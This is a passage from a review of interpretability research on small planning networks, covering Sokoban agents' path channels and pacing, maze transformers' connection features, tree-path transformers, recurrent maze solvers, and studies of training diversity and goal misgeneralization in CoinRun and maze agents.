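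The average gain from thinking time shrank slightly beyond 16 steps, and the network solves at least one level with up to 16 steps but fails it with 32 or more.

The DRC also gains thinking time on its own by walking in circles without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Pacing looks like a mistake because each step reduces the DRC's reward. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most damage.

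If pacing gives the network time to plan, it should happen when the plan is poor, and the plan should improve quickly during it. One test compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in episodes without a cycle. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51 percent at the start of a cycle and 68 percent at the comparison steps. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points per step at the comparison steps. The two groups overlap a lot despite the difference in averages, and some cycles may be accidental.

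Three experiments support this explanation. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with thinking steps of the same length, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps spent standing or circling stayed about the same.

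The network does not appear to represent clearly that the agent is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of 31 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for always answering yes. A habit can therefore be obvious in an agent's behaviour and in its improving plan but hard to detect as a separate concept in the network.

### How the DRC builds a path

Probes show what the DRC's plan contains, but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the computation through the weights of one DRC(3,3) in *Interpreting learned search*, a version of their path-channel paper under another title.

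They began by inspecting all 96 channels of its hidden state. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Twenty path channels track boxes, ten track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no label.

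A path is a chain of high values on neighbouring squares. Short-term channels hold moves for the near future, and long-term channels hold later ones. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed. That direction then moves into a short-term channel.

The network builds a path in several stages:

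1. **Starting.** The first convolutions detect boxes, targets and the agent. They activate path channels ahead of each box and on the approach to each target, so a route begins at both ends.
2. **Extending.** Small sets of weights called plan-extension kernels copy an activation to the next square in the same direction. Some work forwards from the box and others backwards from the target.
3. **Turning.** Other kernels pass the activation to a channel for a different direction. They are weaker, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
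4. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes send negative signals that prevent the route from running past them.
5. **Pruning.** If a route runs into trouble, the same extension kernels carry negative values back along it and weaken the whole branch.
6. **Choosing.** Where short-term channels for several directions are active at one square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest survives.
7. **Acting.** A further group of channels reads the direction at the agent's square, and the next group spreads it across the board for the output layer.

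A simplified formula for "right" channels along one row shows the extension and pruning. If R(x) is the activation at column x, one round of extension gives

R′(x) = R(x) + λ[R(x − 1) + R(x + 1)] − s(x)

where λ is the strength of the extension kernels and s(x) is the stopping signal. The first term in the brackets extends the route forwards and the second extends it backwards. The same two terms spread a negative value to its neighbours. The real network adds gates and many other channels.

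Suppose a box is in column 1 and its target is in column 8, with nothing between them. The route needs a "right" activation in columns 1 to 7. If the first stage marks only columns 1 and 7, extending the route from both ends fills the gap in three rounds. Extending it from the box alone would take six rounds to reach column 7.

When two routes are equally good, the choosing stage has to pick one. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes were active at first. The "down" channel had a slight advantage in its weights and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

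Edits based on the channel labels support the rest of the account. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent at best for the 2024 probes. For the agent channels, the rate was 53.2 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the probes. Agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test did not exclude moves that pushed one.

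In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a version of the network adapted to larger boards could solve long zigzag levels up to 15×15 squares but failed on bigger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used what they had learned about plan extension to adjust the weights, which helped the network solve larger zigzag levels.

One experiment tested the role of memory by replacing the contents of chosen channels with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory. This erased anything the channels had built up over earlier moves. Replacing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Replacing a random set of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels alone does not explain the difference.

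The network therefore relies on the plan it carries from move to move, but this does not show that Sokoban requires such a memory. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) with its memory erased at every step, and it still solved about 95 percent of the easy levels.

Neither group gives a comparable account of a feedforward Sokoban network. The evidence on the two ResNets comes from probes, decoded plans and, in one case, edits. Nobody has traced extension, stopping or choosing through a ResNet's weights. A feedforward design does not rule out such work. Taufeeque and colleagues point to detailed explanations of small transformers, including one that finds paths in binary trees, and to a weight-level explanation of a small part of the image classifier InceptionV1.

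### A plan to read, or a way to watch it form

The ResNet results make it hard to argue that recurrence gives a Sokoban agent its readable plan, because a feedforward network can have one too. The plan of a small recurrent network can even be harder to read than that of a stronger feedforward one. We don't yet know whether recurrence makes the plan somewhat easier to read at equal skill, because Bush and colleagues used the same probes on both designs but did not match the networks on skill.

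Recurrence clearly adds a way to watch the plan form. An experimenter can hold the board still, let the DRC continue computing, and apply one probe to the same layer at every tick. They can then compare the plan's improvement with the agent's success after the same amount of computation. A ResNet also forms intermediate plans, but they lie in different layers, each with its own weights, and the sequence ends at the last layer. Bush and colleagues had to train separate probes for those layers, so a change in the score from one layer to the next can reflect a change in how the plan is represented as well as in the plan itself.

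Reusing weights may also make the mechanism easier to explain. The DRC(3,3) applies the same extension kernels at every tick, so understanding them once explains many steps of the computation. In a ResNet, analysts might have to identify similar kernels separately in every block. This advantage would come from repeating layers within a move, not from carrying memory between moves. The DRC(9,1) carries memory between moves but does not repeat layers within a move, and its weights have not been analyzed this way either.

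## Transformer and convolutional maze solvers

The Sokoban comparisons varied memory but kept the convolutions, so every network that researchers probed had activations laid out like the board. The maze transformers lack this layout, but researchers can still read and edit their representations, so the layout is not necessary for doing so. It is much harder to tell whether the layout helps, because the work on these transformers and the work on the convolutional maze agent differ in architecture and almost everything else.

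### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined a maze-solving agent that had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When tests put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes walked to the corner anyway. They studied 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which mattered even when the walking distance was equal, although an ideal maze solver would ignore it.

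They then looked through the 128 channels halfway through the network and picked out 11 whose positive values were at the cheese's location. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and it should mislead the agent when the cheese is in a different place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40 percent when it was in a different place. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry other information.

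A second test covered every open square of 30 mazes. Swapping the 11 cheese channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88 percentage points when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 points when its place was random. As a control, swapping 11 randomly chosen other channels changed them by 0.60 and 0.54 points. Only the cheese channels responded to the cheese's position, but about 70 percent of their effect occurred even when that position stayed the same. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

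To score the edits that redirect the agent, they calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

where π₁ to π_t are the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route to the target, so P is a typical probability per move. On 13×13 mazes with no cheese, editing one activation gave an average P of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller change to each, gave 0.695. These values are less impressive than they look. If every move on a ten-move route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the route without a deviation only 1.3 percent of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

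Putting real cheese at the target redirected the agent better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the 11 channels do not cover. The edits worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner, so the agent's existing tendency to head for that corner limited how far an edit could move it.

### Connections stored at semicolons

A maze transformer has to build its map of the maze from a list of connections between cells. In the format that Spies and colleagues used, each connection takes four tokens: one cell, an arrow, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The connections are listed in random order, so a token's position in the text doesn't indicate a position in the maze.

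They examined two transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, units that each draw on their own selection of earlier tokens. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's copy cell coordinates into the semicolons. A head that draws on the token one place before a semicolon copies the second cell of the connection, and a head that draws on the token three places before it copies the first. After one layer, the vector at a semicolon therefore holds a whole connection, although the semicolon itself carries no information about the maze.

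Stan's heads divide the cells into "even" and "odd", like the colours of a chessboard. One head attends mainly to even cells, another mainly to odd cells, and a third covers cells they miss. Neighbouring cells are always in opposite groups, so together the heads attend to both cells in every connection. After roughly the hundredth token, the same heads attend five and seven tokens back instead, and each semicolon then stores the connection before the one it follows. An analyst who assumed that every semicolon stores the connection it follows would mislabel the later part of the list.

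Ivanitskiy and colleagues had earlier read every wall from a single token, the marker that opens the path. They trained four linear probes for every cell, one for the wall on each side. In their best network, which has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, the probes were most accurate at layer 2 and less accurate after that. The average accuracy slightly overstates how well the probes work because the outer walls never change, so 24 of the 144 answers on a 6×6 board are the same in every maze.

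A smaller network of about 1.2 million parameters, trained only on corridors without forks, developed no clear linear map. It still had a head in layer 5 that attended mostly to cells one step away through an open passage, so it used some information about walls that the probes could not read at the path marker. In a wider set of training runs, some networks solved mazes well without a decodable map, but the very best ones had one. The map also became clearer at the stages of training when performance improved most. These correlations suggest that the map helps networks solve mazes, but a better network might simply develop a clearer map as a by-product.

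### What the autoencoders added

Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to steer maze transformers with probe directions had failed. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors after the first layer. Replacing these vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions did not change the transformers' behaviour, so the features preserved the information needed for that behaviour.

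Each of the decision trees that labelled the features learned from 10,000 examples, half with the connection in question and half without. Terry had one feature per connection. Stan had two, a specific feature for the connection and a generic one that appeared with every connection. Roughly, if g is the generic direction and c_k the direction for connection k, Stan's semicolon contains

v = a·g + b·c_k + other information

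where a and b are the strengths of the two features. A probe that learns to detect the connection can use both directions at once. It then reads the maze correctly, but an edit along its direction also disturbs the generic signal. An autoencoder separates the two, so researchers can change c_k alone.

Spies and colleagues suggest that this is why the earlier edits failed. The explanation is plausible, but the networks and token positions changed as well as the tool. Ivanitskiy and colleagues read the maze at the marker that opens the path, while the successful edits were at the semicolons. A direct test would edit along probe directions at the semicolons in both Stan and Terry. If the explanation is right, these edits should work in Terry and fail in Stan.

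The heads and the autoencoder features also gave consistent results. Spies and colleagues calculated what Stan's three heads would write for each connection and compared it with the autoencoder's features. The two agreed closely once the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature from the specific one, a multiplier chosen to give the best match. In a second test, which did not depend on this multiplier, they replaced each head's output with its average on mazes without the connection, and the corresponding features responded.

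### Adding a connection and removing one

Spies and colleagues added a connection by raising its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen in a small sample, and removed one by setting the feature to zero. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the network's path fitted the altered maze.

In Stan, adding a connection worked 35 percent of the time and removing one never worked. The failed removals are not evidence for or against the feature, because a removal test starts from a maze with one extra connection. This makes the text longer than any in Stan's training data, and Stan could not solve such mazes even before the edit. The successful additions show that Stan could sometimes reason about an extra connection when it was added through the activations, which kept the text at its usual length.

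Terry could handle longer texts, but adding connections still worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer relies more on the presence of connections than on their absence, but the two tests also start from different mazes. Additions start from a familiar maze, while removals start from one with an extra connection, which creates a loop if the maze was already fully connected. The networks had trained only on mazes without loops.

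The input format could produce the same asymmetry, because the text lists every connection but no walls. After a removal, the two cells are still next to each other in the text, so later layers can find them there. After an addition, the text contains no wall to conflict with the new connection. Training a network on lists of walls would test this, since the asymmetry should reverse if the input format is the cause.

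The convolutional agent also had asymmetries, but their direction varied. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked when added but not when subtracted. These results count against a general rule that features are easier to switch on than off. They do not contradict the results from Terry, because adding a second copy of cheese that is already visible differs from adding a passage where there was a wall.

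### Everything that differs between the two lines of work

These studies differ in the ways listed in the table, so we can't conclude from them that convolutional networks store goals in readable maps or that transformers need autoencoders.

| | Convolutional agent | Maze transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 15 convolutional layers | 6 or 12 attention layers |
| Input | Image of 64×64 pixels | Text that lists connections |
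| Largest maze, counting walls as squares | 25×25 | 13×13 |
| Source of learning | Reward for reaching the cheese | Recorded solutions |
| Output | One of five actions | A whole path, cell by cell |
| Fresh observation after each move | Yes | No, only the text so far |
| Moves through walls | Impossible | Possible |
| Goal during training | Always in the top-right corner | Named in each text |
| Success | 71 percent of mazes with a decision square | 94 to 97 percent for Terry and Stan |
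| Concept sought | Position of the goal | Connections between cells |
| Way of finding it | Inspecting channels by eye | Probes, attention patterns, autoencoders |
| Edit | Activations or whole channels | One feature at every semicolon |
| Score for an edit | Probability per move on the direct route | Share of paths that fit the altered maze |

The scores in the last row can't be used to rank the agents, because Stan's 35 percent is a success rate for whole paths and the convolutional agent's 0.647 is an average probability per move. Even if both agents were scored the same way, the gap between them would also reflect a dozen other conditions and their interactions.

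Mini and colleagues looked for the location of the cheese, which the image already shows as a patch of colour in one place. A convolutional network passes that patch on in roughly the same place. Spies and colleagues looked for the layout of the walls, which their network had to assemble from separate tokens. This choice of concept matters, because the results might have looked quite different if the teams had exchanged concepts. The text names the target cell after a fixed marker, and the image shows every wall at its own position, so a simple probe could probably read either one near the input.

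The best concept to probe for may also be one that people would not think of first. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an eight-layer transformer trained on worked Sudoku solutions. Its activations are organised around rows, columns and boxes, the units that Sudoku's rules apply to, rather than cell by cell, as a human analyst would expect. A study that probed only for the contents of single cells could have underestimated how interpretable this network is.

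Ivanitskiy and colleagues planned to study different classes of networks on the same task with entirely different input formats, to see whether similar maps emerge. If similar maps do emerge, that would be good evidence that the map depends on the task. If they don't, the architecture and the input format would be equally plausible explanations, because both would have changed.

### The same maze as a list and as a grid

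Changing the input format, which has its own row in the table, can make a large difference to a single network. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial language models the same mazes both as a list of connections, much like the one above, and as a grid of characters with symbols for walls, open squares, start and end. Both formats were text, so the study did not compare text with images. The models were not the strongest available even in 2026.

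The table shows the percentage of 50 5×5 mazes that each model solved without worked examples, first when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then when it asked only for the path.

| Model | List, with reasoning | Grid, with reasoning | List, plain prompt | Grid, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 8 | 34 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 14 | 16 |
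| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The list raised Gemini's score by 52 points with reasoning but lowered it by 26 with a plain prompt. For GPT-5-mini, the format hardly mattered. All the scores are probably a little low, because the mazes could contain loops and Li and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference path.

The study concludes that the models rely on format-specific patterns instead of abstract spatial reasoning. It did not examine activations, so it cannot show whether a model failed to represent the grid or represented it and failed to use it. In a comparison of architectures, a convolutional network that reads images and a transformer that reads lists may differ in skill, and consequently in interpretability, because of the format alone.

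### Two transformers with different position encodings

Stan and Terry are much more alike. Both were trained on the same kind of mazes in the same text format, and both have six layers and vectors of the same width. Spies and colleagues also studied both with the same tools. The relevant difference is how each network represents the order of its tokens.

Stan uses learned encodings. During training, it learns one vector for each position in the text, which it adds to whichever token is at that position. Terry uses rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with the position, so the result of the comparison depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

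Stan has 19,225,660 parameters and Terry has 18,963,516. The difference of 262,144 is exactly the size of Stan's table of 512 positions with 512 numbers each, and it is too small to make size a serious confound. The networks are also nearly matched in skill, as Stan solved 96.6 percent of mazes and Terry solved 94.3 percent.

The number of attention heads is a confound, however. Stan has eight heads per layer and Terry has four, so each of Terry's heads has twice as many dimensions. Stan's two-part code could come from the learned positions, as Spies and colleagues speculate, or from dividing the computation among more, narrower heads. The comparison also covers only one network of each kind, each the best of its type in a search over many settings. A second autoencoder trained on Stan found the same two-part code, which suggests that the code is not an accident of the autoencoder, but does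 not show that a second network with learned encodings would develop it.

The evidence is better on how the two encodings handle longer inputs. Of the transformers in the search, only those with rotary encodings could solve any mazes with more connections than they had seen in training. This result comes from many networks, though their other settings also varied.

Comparing the pair therefore narrows the possible causes to position encoding and head count, but can't separate the two. Two transformers of almost equal size and skill can store the same facts in different forms, and a method that edits one direction at a time may work better on one than the other. If transformers vary that much, researchers who study one transformer and one convolutional network could easily mistake a detail of that transformer for a property of all transformers.

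### A path-finding mechanism without a grid

The maze transformers have readable maps, but neither paper traces how a network turns its map into a path. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simpler setting, binary trees, where each node has one parent and at most two children. The input lists the tree's connections, or edges, followed by a goal and the root, and the transformer must write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each, it solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

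Going down the tree requires a choice wherever a node has two children, but going up never does. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, makes this point: to find the way from root to goal, a network first has to find the way from goal to root and then reverse it. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues likewise starts at the goal. Suppose the path is R, A, C, G, with the root R as the current node and G as the goal:

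1. The first layer copies each parent into the token of its child, so the token for G also contains C. It copies the goal G into the current position as well.
2. The second layer looks for the edge that ends in G and copies its parent, C, to the current position.
3. The third layer does the same for C and finds A.
4. The fourth layer finds that A's parent is R, the current node, so the next step is A.

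The first step resembles the gathering of connections at semicolons. A probe at a child's token identified the edge with an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

With six layers, the network can climb five edges in this way. To test the account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head does nothing except supply that node, the replacement should be harmless. They measured

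share recovered = (loss after replacement − loss of random guessing) / (original loss − loss of random guessing)

and recovered close to 100 percent for paths of up to five edges.

Longer paths need more sequential steps than the layers can provide. The network therefore climbs from several nodes at once and stores the partial routes at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins the routes where they overlap. Replacing the contents of these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five and a large effect beyond that. As a fallback, the last two layers favour child nodes that have children of their own, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is still far away.

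Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled lists but analysed only lists that ran from the leaves up to the root, so their account does not cover the full range of inputs. They say that other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms with different storage tokens. The task is also easier to analyse than a maze, because each edge has a direction and the network has separate tokens for parents and children.

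Even so, this result bears more directly on the main question than the maze studies do. The network has no grid, no convolutions, no hidden state and no activations laid out like its world, but researchers could still trace much of its method step by step. None of those four features is therefore necessary for a mechanistic explanation. The network does share complete information, fixed rules and small size with the Sokoban and maze agents, so this result cannot show whether those are necessary.

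The tree-climbing heads also qualify the idea from the Sokoban work that reusing weights makes a mechanism easier to explain. These heads are in different layers and have separate weights, but one description covers them because they learned the same operation. Reusing weights would have guaranteed this repetition, whereas this network developed it during training.

### Recurrent and implicit networks on the same mazes

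Networks that are given mazes as images usually learn from reward, but another group learns from solutions. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the task. The input image shows white passages, black walls, a green start and a red end. The network must mark every pixel on the shortest path in a single output image, without choosing any actions.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, compared two networks of this kind with 0.78 million parameters each. DT-Net is recurrent and applies the same block over and over:

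u_j = T(u_(j−1), d)

where d is the maze, T is the block and u_j is the state after j passes. PI-Net is an implicit network, which defines its answer as a state that the block leaves unchanged, u = T(u, d), and searches for that state. Both trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels. With 3,000 passes, DT-Net solved every one of the test mazes up to 99×99, while PI-Net became less accurate above 59×59.

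To find out how DT-Net solves mazes, Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling. This algorithm blocks every dead end except the start and the goal, then blocks the new dead ends this creates, until none remain. This leaves only the solution in a maze without loops, but any loops in the maze also remain because they have no dead ends.

Dead-end filling is a short explanation of DT-Net's behavior, and it matched the network's output exactly on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes. The stronger evidence comes from mazes with loops, where the network made the algorithm's characteristic mistakes. Mazes without loops contribute little, since any network that solves them agrees with any correct algorithm.

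But dead-end filling failed as an explanation after a small change to the mazes. In the training mazes, the start had only one neighbouring passage. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. An explanation can therefore fit more than 100,000 test cases and still be wrong about the mechanism if all the cases share a property that the mechanism depends on.

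PI-Net scored far lower on agreement with dead-end filling, mostly because the test required every pixel to match. Its outputs often looked like the algorithm's with a few pieces of the path missing. With partial credit, the two networks' scores would have been much closer.

PI-Net's internal state always settled on a fixed state. DT-Net's usually ended up alternating between two states, as it did in 98 of 100 mazes of size 59×59, and sometimes between two loops of states. This difference did not affect accuracy. However, an alternating network's activations can differ between even and odd passes even though its answer is the same, so a probe trained at one pass may fail at the next.

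Knutson and colleagues also trained three convolutional networks on identical sets of 9×9 mazes: DT-Net, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and FF-Net, a 30-layer feedforward network. This comes closer to a controlled comparison than the pair of maze solvers above, though FF-Net has about ten times as many weights as IT-Net and the training methods differed. They mainly compared accuracy, and none of the three networks was a transformer.

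Knutson and colleagues varied how often the training mazes contained loops by opening each remaining wall with a small probability. With a 1 percent probability, about 15 percent of 9×9 mazes would gain at least one loop, since each has 16 walls that could open. Even this small change raised overall test accuracy sharply, most of all for DT-Net. The recurrent and implicit networks then performed almost equally well, and Knutson and colleagues infer that the variety of training mazes mattered more than the choice of model. But the networks trained on mazes with loops generalized less well to larger mazes, and they made less consistent mistakes, which the researchers could no longer match to a known algorithm.

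## Level diversity, goal placement and size of the state

The effect of loops on Knutson and colleagues' networks suggests that the training environment can change how well researchers can explain a network of a given design. Other groups have varied or compared how many levels an agent trains on, where its goal can be, and how many numbers describe the state. Only the researchers who studied the number of levels rated the internal features of a whole series of networks.

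### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a convolutional network for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, the platform game from Pandev's comparison. The game generates new levels at random. The only reward is a coin at the end of the level, and the agent has to dodge buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach it. The network has no memory and chooses each action based on a single 64×64 image.

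To find features that matter to the network, they divided its value estimate among the activations of its third convolutional layer. If A stands for those activations and F for the rest of the network, the value estimate is F(A), and the share of activation A_i is

share_i = A_i × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂A_i (αA) dα

The integral is the average slope of F with respect to A_i as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The shares add up to F(A) − F(0), the estimate minus its value when all activations are zero. The researchers then compressed the layer's channels into a few features and looked at the patches of real game images that activated each feature most strongly. Some features picked out coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

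An edit confirmed that the network uses the buzzsaw feature. If v is the feature's direction, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

A′ = A − (v·A) v / ‖v‖²

which removes everything along v. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised that share to 32.2 percent, so the network must also detect them in some other way.

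The readable features were at the level of objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomises. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised colour combinations for recognising them. The later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training varies enough at that level.

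The argument for "only if" is that a network that encounters little variety can memorise instead of learning general features, and they expect only general features to be interpretable. They hold the "if" half less strictly, because a network can do its task without representing variety that is irrelevant to it. They still expect variety to be enough to produce interpretable features in most practical cases.

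### Fourteen networks and two raters

To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features per network without being shown the number of levels. They judged whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense (a background object, for example, should have no effect). The published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of features out of eight, so the raters presumably gave partial credit.

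The table averages the published figures for each set.

| Training levels | Unseen levels solved (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.8 to 52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.3 to 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10.0 to 21.3 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.8 to 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.8 to 90.0 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75.0 to 90.0 |
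| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70.0 to 96.3 |

The trend is large compared with the noise. Every rating of a network trained on 30,000 or more levels is higher than every rating of a network trained on 3,000 or fewer, even though the raters sometimes disagreed badly. One researcher gave a network trained on 100 levels 52.5 percent, and the other gave it 8.75 percent.

Interpretability ratings did not closely track success on unseen levels. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 points but the ratings did not improve. Between 10,000 and 30,000, success rose by only 1.3 points while the ratings rose by about 17. The contrast in the second comparison is partly an effect of the scale, because success was already so close to the maximum that a gain of 1.3 points halved the failure rate.

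Hilton and colleagues list several flaws in their study. A network that has memorised its levels can predict roughly how long each one takes, so its value estimate rises smoothly, and a rater could guess from the smooth curve that there were few levels. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

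Changing the number of training levels also affected how well the networks generalized, not just the variety of levels they saw. Every network solved over 99.3 percent of its own training levels, but success on unseen levels ranged from 62 to 99 percent. Matching the networks on unseen levels would remove the effect that Hilton and colleagues propose, because they think diversity leads to interpretable features by improving generalization.

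The number of levels is also confounded with repetition. For the same amount of training, an agent trained on 100 levels sees each one about 1,000 times as often as an agent trained on 100,000, so memorisation might come from the repetition as much as from the lack of variety.

The method may also be better suited to networks with more varied training. Hilton and colleagues developed it on a network trained with unlimited levels, and that network's clearest features were in its third layer. A network trained on few levels might have its clearest features in another layer.

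They had also removed the residual connections from a standard architecture and cut its convolutional layers from 12 to 5 to make it easier to interpret, which concentrated the object features in one layer. These changes alone would not produce a trend among networks that share them, but diversity might have a different effect in the standard architecture.

### Evidence that complicates the hypothesis

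In the original study, Hilton and colleagues tried to generate synthetic images that activate each feature. This technique works well on image classifiers, but here it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. If CoinRun's limited stock of visual patterns was the cause, more visual variety should have helped. They retrained the network with randomly generated sprites and separately tried adding noise to the images, but neither made a noticeable difference.

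They suggest judging diversity relative to what the task requires, since an agent can still solve the altered game by recognising a few small arrangements of pixels. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Unless researchers can measure the required diversity in advance, they can explain any failure to find readable features by saying the training was not diverse enough.

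Whether an agent needs many levels to generalize also depends on the agent. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels got through the first several in most games, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. By contrast, *Witness* (2026), a study of interactive puzzle games, trained agents on fixed levels and found that their gains carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules. In one game, the average number of training levels completed rose from 1.19 to 6.44 after ten training steps.

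The *Witness* agents could already complete one to three levels per game on average before this training, so the necessary variety may have come from what they learned earlier. The study measured only behaviour, but agents like these would be useful for testing the hypothesis because they generalize without much variety in the levels. If their features were readable, generalization would look more important than the number of levels.

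DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* offers a possible counterexample to "only if". It examines a small network trained for 20,000 games of Ms. Pacman, an Atari game that doesn't generate new levels at random. A sparse autoencoder on the network's last hidden layer had 2,048 features, about 80 percent of which never became active in a test of 1,000 games. Some of the rest were readable. One responded when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it discouraged the agent from turning back.

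That feature is easy to describe because the layout is familiar, but it would be of little use in a game that rearranged its corridors, so it counts against the assumption that only general features are interpretable. The training did have some variety, because the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time and the agent sometimes moved at random. DuPlessie also inspected only some of the features and did not train a comparison network on more varied levels, so the result can't show whether variety would have made more features readable.

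### Moving the goal

A game can have 100,000 different layouts and still put the goal in the same place every time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the goal moves after training. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

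Researchers trained maze agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the top-right corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16, and then tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better. But the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner was already an unreliable way to find the cheese during training.

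CoinRun agents needed less variation than the maze agents. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced their tendency to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere. The two games differ in layout, movement and how the goal varied, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made the maze agents more likely to head for a particular location.

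Success rates alone can also give the wrong impression of an agent's goal. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on the game of the same name, with the coin always at the right-hand end, collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would get the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

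### Fifteen maze networks, one examined inside

Mini and colleagues describe 15 maze agents, trained with region sizes from 1 to 15, that are a good starting point for a controlled comparison. All have the same architecture, and each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. But there seems to be only one network for each size, so differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to the random seed.

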